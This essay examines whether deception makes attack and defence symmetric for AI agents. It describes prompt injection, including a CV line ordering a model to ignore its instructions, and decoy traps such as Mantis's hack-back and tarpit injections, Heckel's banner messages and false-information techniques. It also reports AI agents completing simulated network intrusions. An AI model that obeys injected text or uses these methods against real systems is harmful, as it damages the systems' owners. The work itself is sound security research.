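# Offence-defence balance in the security of AI agents that can be deceived or used to attack

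## AI agents, decoys and what an offence-defence balance measures

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using tools over many steps. It runs commands, reads files, opens web pages and uses the results to decide what to do next. Such agents can write software, answer email and break into computer systems. An agent directed to break into systems is an attacking agent, whether it is directed by a criminal or by a company testing its own network. Agents on both sides have to read text written by other people, sometimes their opponents, and a language model cannot reliably tell whether that text is honest or whether its author has any right to give orders. Attackers and defenders can therefore try to fool each other's agents. The offence-defence balance is roughly how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend, and the question is whether this deception makes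 attack and defence more alike or leaves one side better off.

### How an agent reads and acts

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model tools and instructions and runs its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The cycle at the core of that harness is common to agents generally.

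The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, and one user request can take hundreds of rounds. In Bolin's example, a user wants a diagram added to a project's README, the file that introduces a piece of software. The model returns a tool call to print the file, the harness runs it, and the file's text becomes part of the prompt for the model's next response.

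Those words also stay in the model's input. Codex adds each new output to the end of the history, so the model still reads a sentence from step three at step fifty, unless the harness has condensed the history to save space.

Now suppose the agent is attacking a server. It scans the machine, which replies with a list of open services and their version numbers. The harness passes the reply to the model, and the model picks a matching exploit. But the server's owner can put anything in that reply. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, point out that older attack tools kept a human between one step and the next, whereas an autonomous agent adds deceptive material directly to the evidence it uses to choose its next action. Defenders have already begun to build traps that exploit this.

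A defender's agent is similarly exposed because it reads material that an attacker can write. A coding agent reads files from repositories that strangers maintain, and an agent that looks up a software flaw reads whatever web pages its search returns.

### Prompt injection, honeypots and canary credentials

Prompt injection means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One applicant has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

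Databases once had a problem that looks similar, because an attacker could type commands into a web form and the database would run them. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Developers can make injection harder by training a model to favour its proper instructions and by labelling outside text as data, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever solve the problem as completely as programmers did for databases.

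The harm an injection can do depends on the tools the agent has. The recruiter's model can at worst give a bad score, but an assistant that handles email on its own can do more harm. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes such an assistant receiving a message, addressed to it, that orders it to forward mail.

A decoy is a fake asset that a defender plants to mislead or reveal an intruder. Unlike prompt injection, it does not need to give the agent instructions, only false information. A model that ignores every instruction from untrusted sources could still believe a false claim that a server runs outdated software, so better defences against prompt injection would not by themselves make agents immune to decoys.

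A honeypot is a decoy system or service that its owner wants intruders to attack under observation. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to know how your business is using honeypots*, the NCSC emphasises in its definition that the owner learns about the intruder's techniques, tools and infrastructure. GasPot, one of the honeypots that Cordeiro and colleagues study, imitates the gauge that monitors a filling station's fuel tanks.

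A canary credential is a fake password or key whose use raises an alarm. Canary, a vendor of decoys, issues keys that appear to open a company's Amazon cloud account. The company leaves one in a private code repository or on a developer's machine. Nobody has an honest reason to use the key, and if someone does, the company gets an alert 2 to 30 minutes later. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes a break-in at that software company. The intruder tested a planted key, which alerted staff, and they contained the intrusion within minutes.

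A honeypot has to stay convincing for as long as its owner wants to watch the intruder, while a canary credential only has to convince the intruder once.

### The balance as a ratio of costs

The offence-defence balance comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. In computer security, the equivalent is what an attacker must spend to succeed divided by what a defender must spend to prevent it. If an intruder must spend $3 million to get past $1 million of protection, the ratio is 3 to 1. A higher ratio favours the defender. These amounts can include the value of staff time and computing power.

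Using a single figure of this kind assumes that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) drop this assumption in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* and examine what happens to the balance when both sides invest more. In one of their examples, a country builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good, because the attacker goes round it. Extending it along the whole border doubles the cost but far more than doubles the wall's value.

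They then apply the same reasoning to software. A "zero day" is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Let a system contain $N$ flaws, let the attacker and the defender put in search efforts $A$ and $D$, and let one unit of effort find one flaw on average. The number of zero days the attacker can expect is

$$E[S] = \min\{N,A\}\cdot\frac{N-\min\{N,D\}}{N}.$$

The expected number of zero days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share of flaws the defender missed. If there are ten flaws and both sides invest equally, the attacker expects 0.9 zero days when each side invests one unit, 2.5 at five units, 1.6 at eight and none at ten. Equal growth in investment therefore favours the attacker at first and later the defender.

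The cost ratio follows the same course. To expect a single zero day, the attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort against a defender who has spent one. Against a defender who has spent five, two units are enough, a ratio of only 0.4. Against nine, the attacker needs ten, and the ratio is back at about 1.1. (Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves write the ratio the other way up, so that a larger number means an easier attack.)

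For AI, this means better tools for finding flaws could hurt defenders first and help them later, even if both sides get the same tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-run effect of automated discovery ambiguous, since automated tools might also tend to find the same flaws. Such overlap favours the defender, because a flaw that both sides find gives the attacker no advantage.

The model is deliberately simple. In it, no new flaws appear during the search, and every flaw the defender finds counts as fixed, which is optimistic for organisations with few staff. More important for agents, the shift towards defence depends on the number of weak points being finite, so that a defender can eventually cover them all. Prompt injection does not obviously fit this condition. David C notes that there are infinitely many ways to rephrase a hostile instruction, so a defender who tries to recognise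 and block them one by one will never finish. A defender can still limit what a fooled agent is able to do, since the number of tools and permissions to restrict is finite, but this does not stop the agent being fooled.

### Three things "symmetric" can mean

The claim that attack and defence are symmetric in the age of AI agents may mean that both sides have the same weakness, that both can exploit it at similar cost, or that neither gains overall, so the cost ratio stays about the same.

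It is easiest to establish that both sides share a weakness, because attacking and defending agents run on the same kind of model in the same kind of loop. But we can infer little from this about how much effort each side needs to exploit the weakness. The owner of a network decides what an intruder's agent will find there and can plant false keys with little effort. An attacker who wants to mislead a defender's agent must first get text in front of it, often without knowing what the agent reads or which tools it has. But the attacker can send the same text to a thousand organisations and needs only one of their agents to obey. An attacking agent that falls for a decoy wastes effort or gives itself away, while a defender's agent may be holding real passwords when it makes a similar mistake.

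Adding equal costs to both sides can also shift the balance. In the earlier example, the attacker must spend $3 million against the defender's $1 million. If coping with deception adds $1 million to each side's costs, the ratio falls from 3 to 1 to 2 to 1, which helps the attacker. With different starting figures, an equal increase could help the defender instead.

An experiment in which a decoy fools an attacking agent is good evidence that such agents can be deceived. It is weaker evidence about the resources needed to deceive them, and on its own it is almost no evidence about whether attackers or defenders gain.

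### How well deception works on people

Defenders used decoys against human intruders first, and the results give a baseline for judging how agents behave. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with more than 130 professional red-teamers, people whom organisations hire to attack their systems as a test. Each attacked a separate copy of a simulated company network with 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. For some participants, the researchers added 50 decoys that answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but no exploit worked on them. Some participants, with or without decoys, got a one-line warning: "There may be deception on the network." The four groups therefore had decoys, a warning, both, or neither (the control group).

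Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed a day's work by 123 of the 139 people who took part. Participants who faced decoys aimed commands at about 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 for those who did not, and sent them about a quarter less data. There was evidence that six participants who faced decoys stole valuable files, compared with 13 in the groups without decoys, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine.

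That last result is weaker evidence of deception than it seems. A single packet sent to a decoy was enough to raise an alarm, so anyone who scanned the whole network would have raised one, whether or not they were deceived. The red-teamers could not tell decoys from real machines, but they did not prefer decoys either. Of the commands that named a machine's address, 52% named a decoy, which is about what choosing targets at random would have produced, since decoys made up half the machines.

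Decoys can attract attacks and slow attackers down, as well as dilute the targets. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, describes an earlier case study in which a team of three red-teamers targeted the machines that looked most vulnerable. Decoys were 19% of the machines and drew 83% of the exploits. When exploits failed, the team suspected their typing or their tools before they suspected the machines. In a later round, they had the decoy system's user guide. They still found the decoys hard to identify, but they now knew what set off an alarm and avoided it, which meant using older and slower methods.

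In Tularosa, the warning measurably reduced detected attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit, against real machines only when decoys were also present. The control group averaged 3.87 attempts per person, and the group with only a warning averaged 3.82. The average was 2.90 with decoys and no warning, and 0.87 with both. Warned participants touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes, compared with about 21 for unwarned participants, apparently because they were looking for the deception. Only 11 warned participants went on to attempt a login on a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned participants. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the warning slowed people down. It could also mean that some warned participants were successfully avoiding decoys, though just one participant correctly identified any, and that person also mistook several real machines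 for decoys: "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

If the result is right, defenders should want attackers to know that decoys exist. But 90% of organisations prefer not to advertise their use of deception, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. The result may not carry over to real attacks, because participants had one day for a job on which more than half of them usually spend a week or longer. They also faced no live defenders and no penalty for being noisy, and a real intruder with something to lose might respond to the same warning by taking more care.

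*Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) used a quicker test that involved no actual attack. It showed 47 participants (35 security professionals and 12 players of hacking competitions) short pieces of text an intruder might see, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. Participants marked the lines they would exploit and the lines they took for traps. Some texts were harmless, some contained a real weakness, and some contained one of 25 kinds of trap. Participants marked the trap for exploitation in 37% of answers and recognised it in 15%. They marked real weaknesses for exploitation in 44%. In at least 36% of answers, participants flagged an obvious piece of bait, a file called "passwords.txt", as a trap, although plenty of people still wanted to open it.

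The more useful test for a defender was whether a trap draws attention away from a real weakness. The same person saw the same text with and without an added trap. Over 216 pairs, participants marked the real weakness 87 times (about 40%) without the trap and 68 times (31%) with it, a relative fall of 22%. The figure pools five kinds of trap, and only two, both fake lines in a web server's reply, had a significant effect on their own. Participants knew that some of the texts contained traps and took a median of 19 seconds over each text, so the 22% measures where people's attention goes at a first look, and an intruder with a whole day could come back to the weakness later.

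## The case that attack and defence are becoming symmetric

Alex Reed (2026) argues in *When the Honeypot Fights Back* that for AI agents "the arms race is now symmetric". Reed runs AI agents and keeps a list of their security failures, including a flaw in Cursor, an editor in which an AI agent writes code. A stranger could plant commands in a repository, and Cursor's agent would trigger them by downloading the repository and opening a version of it. The agent could not tell that this was an attack. Reed infers that an agent with the same defect, sent to attack somebody else, will also fail to notice that it has entered a honeypot.

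Reed was responding to a post published the same day, 29 April 2026. In *AI-powered honeypots*, Martin Lee of Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, shows how to make a honeypot out of a language model. A short program accepts connections and lets in anyone who enters a specific weak password. It then forwards each command to the model, which is instructed to answer as if it were a junior programmer's Linux machine. Changing a few sentences of the instructions makes the model imitate a smart fridge instead, with records of its temperature and milk. Lee doubts that the fridge would fool a skilled human for long, but he built it for automated attackers, which he expects to prioritise speed over stealth. He hopes such fakes will "level the playing field".

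Lee's post about his honeypot shows that a passable fake now costs very little to make. Reed says the post proves that agents are easy to trick, and that a honeypot that fools a human for minutes can fool an agent indefinitely. The post doesn't support claims this strong, because the honeypot is a demonstration that runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and Lee reports no test of it against an attacking agent. The evidence that attacking agents fall for fakes comes mostly from experiments that began in 2024.

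### One weakness on both sides

A better argument for symmetry than Reed's is that an attacking agent learns about its target mostly from the target's replies, which the owner can falsify. The scanned server described earlier is an example. The agent cannot protect itself by disbelieving every reply, because it would then have no grounds for choosing one exploit over another.

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, Schneier on Security, 2025) applies a model of combat that John Boyd devised with fighter pilots in mind. In the model, the pilot who completes the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) faster has the advantage. AI agents have to observe untrusted sources to be useful, so an opponent can supply the observations. Speed then doesn't help, and it may do harm because a faster loop leaves less time for checking. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of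 agents as both targets and security tools, likewise calls the openness and trust that autonomy requires an "Achilles' heel". An attacking agent is an extreme case because it spends much of its time reading what its victim has chosen to show it, whereas an office assistant reads mostly honest text with an occasional trap in it.

Agents also remain vulnerable to prompt injection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review from September 2026, finds that defences still only reduce the risk. Neither side seems likely to escape the problem alone. Without a cure, both stay exposed. If developers found one, attackers could probably use it too, because they can run the same models or similar ones. Defenders' agents would then be safer, but defenders' own prompt injections would stop working against attackers' agents.

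Agents still differ in how easy they are to reach. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) placed the same injected text in different parts of the agent's surroundings. Agents were more susceptible to it in some places than in others, and the pattern differed from agent to agent.

### Traps that give the attacking agent orders

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, the most aggressive of the early systems. Mantis runs alongside the genuine services on the machine it protects. Its design assumes that the machine has a flaw its owner does not know about and so cannot fix. The owner therefore has to divert the attacker before the attacker finds the flaw.

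Mantis first sets up a decoy service that looks easy to break into. One decoy is a file server that lets anyone log in without a real password. Another is a web login page with a well-known kind of database flaw and an error message that hints at it. Pasquini and colleagues chose these because they are common in hacking competitions, which are covered extensively in models' training data.

The decoy then waits for the agent to exploit the flaw before adding a prompt injection to its next reply. The injection is invisible to a person reading the reply on a screen. Waiting gives the defender some assurance that the visitor is hostile. It also makes the injection more effective, because agents were easier to steer after they had made some progress. Injections written to look like the next step of the break-in worked better than the traditional order to ignore all previous instructions.

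The next step depends on which of two modes the defender has chosen. In counterstrike mode, the injected text leads the agent to fetch and run a program that gives the defender control of the agent's machine. This is a form of hack-back, in which a defender acts against the attacker's own machines, and it raises legal and ethical problems. An attacker can also limit its effect by running the agent on an isolated machine that holds nothing of value.

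The tarpit mode keeps the agent busy instead. The text sends it into a fake file system in which every folder contains more folders. Mantis generates these as the agent explores and gives them promising names. In the experiments, no agent turned back once inside. Mantis can also list thousands of folders at a time, which makes the attack more expensive because the attacker pays for all the text the model reads. The increase depended on the harness. It was larger for an agent that pasted its recent results back into every prompt than for one that cut long prompts short.

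Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three attacking agents. All three ran on GPT-4o, and two also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three "very easy" practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. Each combination of agent, model and machine ran ten times, with a limit of 30 rounds per run. Without Mantis, the agents captured the target file in 134 of 150 runs. With Mantis, they captured it in less than 3% of runs. Mantis worked as intended in about 95% of runs, either taking control of the attacker's machine or holding the agent in the tarpit until the round limit. Most failures happened because the agent bungled its attack on the fake login page, gave up and moved on to a real service.

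Pasquini and colleagues reasonably argue that easy machines are the hardest test for Mantis, because the agent can find the real flaw so quickly. They also had little choice, since their best agent failed every attempt on two more difficult machines with no defence in place, which left nothing for Mantis to prevent. The 95% therefore describes attackers of 2024 that could manage only beginners' exercises and had no warning of any trap. The tarpit held them for at most 30 rounds, not "indefinitely".

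### Which messages work

Heckel (2024) used a simpler trap and compared several messages in *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, a Cambridge master's thesis advised by Adrian Weller. The trap was a honeypot that nobody could log in to. It offered only a banner, the line of text a server sends to identify itself when a program connects. Scanning tools copy banners into their reports, so an attacking agent would read the message when it first scanned the network, before it had attacked anything.

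One message urged the agent to stop. Another told it directly to run a command. The last falsely suggested that the server was vulnerable and that a ready-made exploit was available for download. The download would have given the defender access to the attacker's machine. Heckel tested each message three times on each of three models, then repeated the trials after telling the agent that scan results might contain a prompt injection. The table gives the number of successes out of three, including one result that Heckel scored as a half-success.

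| Message | Agent warned? | Llama 405B | Mistral Large 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plea to stop | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plea to stop | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct command | No | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Direct command | Yes | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fake exploit | No | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Fake exploit | Yes | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Appeals to conscience were nearly useless. The agents remarked on the odd banner and targeted a different service. Offering them something useful for their attack worked much better. Heckel likens them to "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who will run code from anywhere. The warning made GPT-4o reject every direct command, but the model still ran the fake exploit every time.

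Each cell had only three trials, so only differences as large as that one deserve much weight. Llama's zero is also ambiguous, because the model tended to examine the downloaded script before running it and so reached its step limit. Examining the script might have protected it, or it might have fallen for the trick within a few more steps.

Heckel also saw that attackers could copy the idea. An intruder could deliberately set off a security alarm and plant an injection in the material that a defender's agent reads when it investigates. If the agent had permission to change the network, it might then damage the network on the intruder's behalf. Heckel did not test this, but the scenario outlined the symmetry argument almost two years before Reed's post.

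### Deception without instructions

Heckel's direct command and Mantis both rely on prompt injection, so better protection against injection would weaken them. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) looked for methods that would still work despite such protection. Their project began with a 2024 preprint, *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025 as *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* describes six strategies and 15 techniques. Only one of the techniques requires prompt injection, and 11 work by giving the agent false information.

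The title names the three jobs the techniques do. A cloak hides something. For example, a planted note that all known flaws had been fixed could make an agent stop looking for them, even when the note was in an unrelated file. Honey reveals the intruder. Crude honey can also reveal what kind of intruder it is, because a skilled human would avoid a link whose address identifies it as a decoy, but agents often followed such a link. A trap wastes the agent's effort or turns the agent against its owner. In one trap, three files pointed to one another in a loop as the place to find a password. Some models recognised the loop but kept following it to "double check", and one agent began to invent passwords after eight laps.

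To measure how often such material took effect, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues wrote 249 messages and planted each in 17 kinds of place, such as file names, web pages and settings files. They tested them on three attacking agents, each running on four models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B). The average success rate was between 55% and 68%, depending on the model. Wrapping the messages in prompt injections generally lowered the rate, often because the model recognised the manipulation.

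These percentages probably overstate the damage, because a piece of false information counted as a success if it entered the agent's running summary of what it knew about the target, whether or not the agent acted on it.

The full attacks are better evidence. PentestGPT, an agent running on GPT-4o, attacked each of 11 practice machines three times without defences and three times with ten planted items as defences. It never got into a defended machine, which is the basis for the claim of 100% protection. But it also never got into four of the machines when they were undefended, so only the results from the other seven support the claim.

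### Agents that expect a trap

Attackers can read these papers too, and Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested how much that would help them. An unprepared agent on GPT-4o fell for 84% of the traps, and giving it relevant passages from the researchers' own paper reduced that only to 78%. Standing instructions that described the techniques and told the agent to avoid them cut the figure to 1%, but the agent then also rejected 94% of harmless items. A majority vote among several detection methods did best overall, falling for 14% of the traps and rejecting 25% of harmless items.

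They add that even a 14% chance builds up. If each trap works independently of the others, the chance that at least one in ten succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.1419)^{10}\approx 0.78.$$

Assuming independence is generous, because an agent that detects one trap will probably detect others like it. The majority-vote agent still keeps three quarters of its good leads, which an attacker with many possible targets might accept, so "paralysis" is too strong a word. The trade-off was also less severe for other models. With the same informed instructions, Llama 3.1 70B fell for 21% of traps and rejected 29% of harmless items.

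Still, the dilemma supports the symmetry view, because defenders' agents face it too. An agent that investigates alarms has to read logs in which an intruder may have planted entries. If it is suspicious enough to ignore every planted entry, it will also dismiss some genuine ones.

An attacker might instead escape some traps by changing models. In a newer method, the security firm Tracebit places text next to stored secrets that asks for something the attacker's model has been trained to refuse, and the model shuts down. Bruce Schneier writes in a short comment, *Prompt Injections for Defense* (Schneier on Security, August 2026), that this "seems to work", but only on agents with guardrails. He expects more attackers to run local models without them.

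His objection is sound for traps that depend on the model refusing, but much weaker against a fake exploit or an endless file system, which offer the agent what it is already looking for. Guardrails sometimes protected the attacker. In the Mantis experiments, models tended to reject an undisguised command to hand over their own machine because they recognised it as malicious, so Pasquini and colleagues had to disguise it. A model with its refusals removed might have obeyed the undisguised command.

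### What the symmetry view requires

This view is correct only if attacking agents fall for deception. Agents built on 2024 models clearly did. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a report by the security vendor Horizon3.ai on tests of 21 models, concludes that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons than it works on people.

Traps must also keep deceiving attacking agents after the agents' operators learn about them. Adding a single warning to an agent's instructions is a weak test of this, because a determined attacker can do more, such as study a failed attack, filter out known traps or put a person back in charge of doubtful decisions. Pasquini and colleagues expect attackers to do such things and count it as a gain for defenders, since an attack that needs human supervision is slower and harder to repeat on a large scale. However, a supervised attack can still succeed.

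Finally, the case for symmetry requires attacking agents to be no harder to mislead than defenders' agents. The experiments with Mantis, Heckel's banner and *Cloak, Honey, Trap* tested only attacking agents, so they cannot show whether this is true. A fair comparison would expose both sides' agents to deception of similar quality and measure the resources the deceiver used for each success.

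## The case that attackers keep the advantage

Even if attackers' and defenders' agents are equally easy to fool, they do different jobs, and several writers on security argue that AI helps more with the attacker's job.

### One way in

A defender has to guard every way into a system because an attacker needs only one. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) applies this to software flaws, where an attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not found and fixed.

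Suppose an organisation has 100 points where an intruder might get in, and each is secure 99% of the time. If the lapses are independent, all 100 are secure at a given moment with probability $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$, so an attacker who can test every point finds an opening about 63% of the time. Paying skilled people to test every point used to cost more than most targets were worth, but AI agents make it cheap.

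That calculation covers only getting in. An intruder then has to move through the network and can be noticed at each step. Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps and each has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that somebody acts on. The defender then catches the intruder with probability $1-0.95^{32}\approx 0.81$, because the attacker now has to get every step right. If nobody answers alarms, the 5% becomes zero and the attacker keeps the advantage for the whole intrusion.

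The case that attackers keep the advantage depends heavily on who is defending. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) cite a similar objection by the scholar Rebecca Slayton, who argues that the balance depends on the cost of building and managing a capable organisation, which differs between actors. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that well-resourced defenders may gain from AI while others fall further behind.

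### Failed attacks and failed repairs

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a different argument from Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. Attackers get a clear signal when they succeed, because the exploit works or the planted malware contacts its owner. An automated tool can therefore try something, check the result and try again. Defensive work often has no such signal.

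Defenders work on live systems, so their mistakes can cause disruption even when a failed attack would have no consequences for the attacker. A patch can take down the VPN that staff use to connect, and a new firewall rule can block part of the business. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon says that if a botched defence takes down the company's IT, some board members will consider it about as bad as an attack, except that they will have someone to blame.

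An attacker who loses little by failing can keep trying. If one attempt succeeds 30% of the time, five independent attempts produce at least one success 83% of the time. Repeated attempts on one network are rarely independent, though. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time, and a failed attempt can prompt the defender to fix the vulnerability. An attacker who will accept any victim can avoid the second problem by trying five organisations once each, but a spy who wants one company's research cannot.

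Deception could weaken Chismon's argument, because a decoy can fake the signal of success. The fake login page in the Mantis experiments let agents "break in" to a service that held nothing. The attacker may eventually notice that the break-in gained nothing of value, but only after wasting effort and possibly raising an alarm.

Chismon regards safe autonomous defence as an unsolved research problem, so he leaves open the possibility that the gap will narrow. For now, he recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts.

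### The wait between a fix and its installation

A security fix protects customers only once they install it, and announcing the flaw helps attackers exploit it. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 finding that turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. At that speed, a company that installs updates within two weeks would usually be safe. If an agent can write the exploit in a day, the same company is open to attack for up to 13 days. Most companies probably take longer to install updates, since the British government found that only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of doing so within two weeks.

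Murphy and Stone give two examples from 2017. The WannaCry attack used EternalBlue, the Windows exploit that the red-teamers in the Tularosa study also tried, to hit hundreds of thousands of computers. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. The credit agency Equifax learned in March of a flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, and patched its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the attack. An audit years earlier had recommended that Equifax automate its patching and keep an accurate inventory of its systems, but it had done neither.

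Both cases predate AI agents, so they show how slow repair can be but not how much worse AI makes it. AI also helps software makers fix flaws faster. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in a single month, according to the NCSC's chief executive, quoted in Martin's (2026) *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But each fix is another change for customers to install. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the agency's warning that searching for flaws with AI can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for prioritising and fixing what it finds. By December 2026 the NCSC wanted IT teams to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. An organisation that runs old, custom-built software probably can't do that, though one whose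 machines update themselves might.

### Organisations that invest little

Murphy and Stone use "trailing-edge" for organisations of this second kind, which have few security staff, depend on old software and struggle with routine tasks such as patching. "Leading-edge" organisations, such as the largest technology companies, can afford to search their own code with AI and fix what they find.

This difference matters in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws. In the earlier example with ten flaws, the defender eventually came out ahead because both sides kept investing more. If the defender instead stays at one unit, the attacker expects 0.9 zero days after investing one unit, 4.5 after five and 9 after ten. The shift towards defence never happens, because it requires the defender's investment to keep up with the attacker's.

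Murphy and Stone argue that trailing-edge organisations have got by because there are more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them. Skilled attackers are scarce, they choose victims who are likely to pay, and some fear arrest. Most weak organisations therefore escape notice, and a year without an attack gives them no reason to increase their security budgets. AI removes much of this accidental protection. Agents can do work that once needed an expert, which makes less profitable victims worth attacking. Agents may also make attackers harder to identify, because investigators rely on human habits such as reusing malware and keeping regular working hours.

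Attackers might still hold back to avoid provoking a government. Murphy and Stone doubt it, because restraint is harder to coordinate among more attackers and because attackers misjudge the damage they will do. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, is more optimistic. It notes that easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit caused similar alarm in the 2000s, then became standard equipment for attackers and serious defenders alike. But the commentary still expects some organisations to be exposed before they can respond, and it describes only "serious" defenders as adopting the tools, so it only partly answers Murphy and Stone.

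Murphy and Stone's prediction of many more attacks was slow to show signs of coming true. In early November 2026, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, all using familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). One would expect this pattern from Murphy and Stone's argument.

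### Speed and scale

In a report on detecting attacking agents, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) add that agents could pursue thousands of targets at once and tailor the attack to each. Preparing an operation against a well-protected target currently takes months. If agents shorten that preparation, defenders will also have less time to notice and respond, and defences that wait for a human analyst would be weakened most.

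A worm, an older kind of automated attack that spreads by itself, behaves the same way on every machine, so one patch can stop it everywhere. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to adapt at each step, so that no single patch would stop them all. This view may be too pessimistic about deception as a defence. A thousand agents running on the same model and harness could vary their commands and still tend to fall for the same decoy.

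### Complete intrusions in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how far agents can get without human help on simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

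Later results came quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also finished Cooling Tower, a network focused on industrial equipment. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone with enough computing power can run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

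| Reported in 2026 | Network | Model | Complete intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| July | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
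| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The two older networks were easy targets because the agent started with network access, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated research company with three separate Windows domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The agents began with a network connection but no passwords for those domains. They had to recover a stored form of the administrator's password for the research domain, which they did by forming hypotheses about the protected services, testing them and building their own tools. The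 median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

In August, Woodward and Rogoyski had written that AI exploits existing gaps and "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". Zero Energy makes that claim harder to defend but does not refute it. A misconfigured router let the agents fake connections from inside the network and skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first. A security company had helped build the network and the NCSC had helped review its design, so the mistake also illustrates how hard it is to guard every way in.

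Other conditions favoured the agents. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the software updates dated from before September 2026, and one Windows protection for stored passwords was off. Most important, neither people nor AI responded to alarms. On the other hand, the network had no real users to trick and no forgotten old systems like those that led to the Equifax breach. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, tested the model on current commercial hardware and software with no planted flaws. The test found large improvements, but the model solved none of the hardest challenges.

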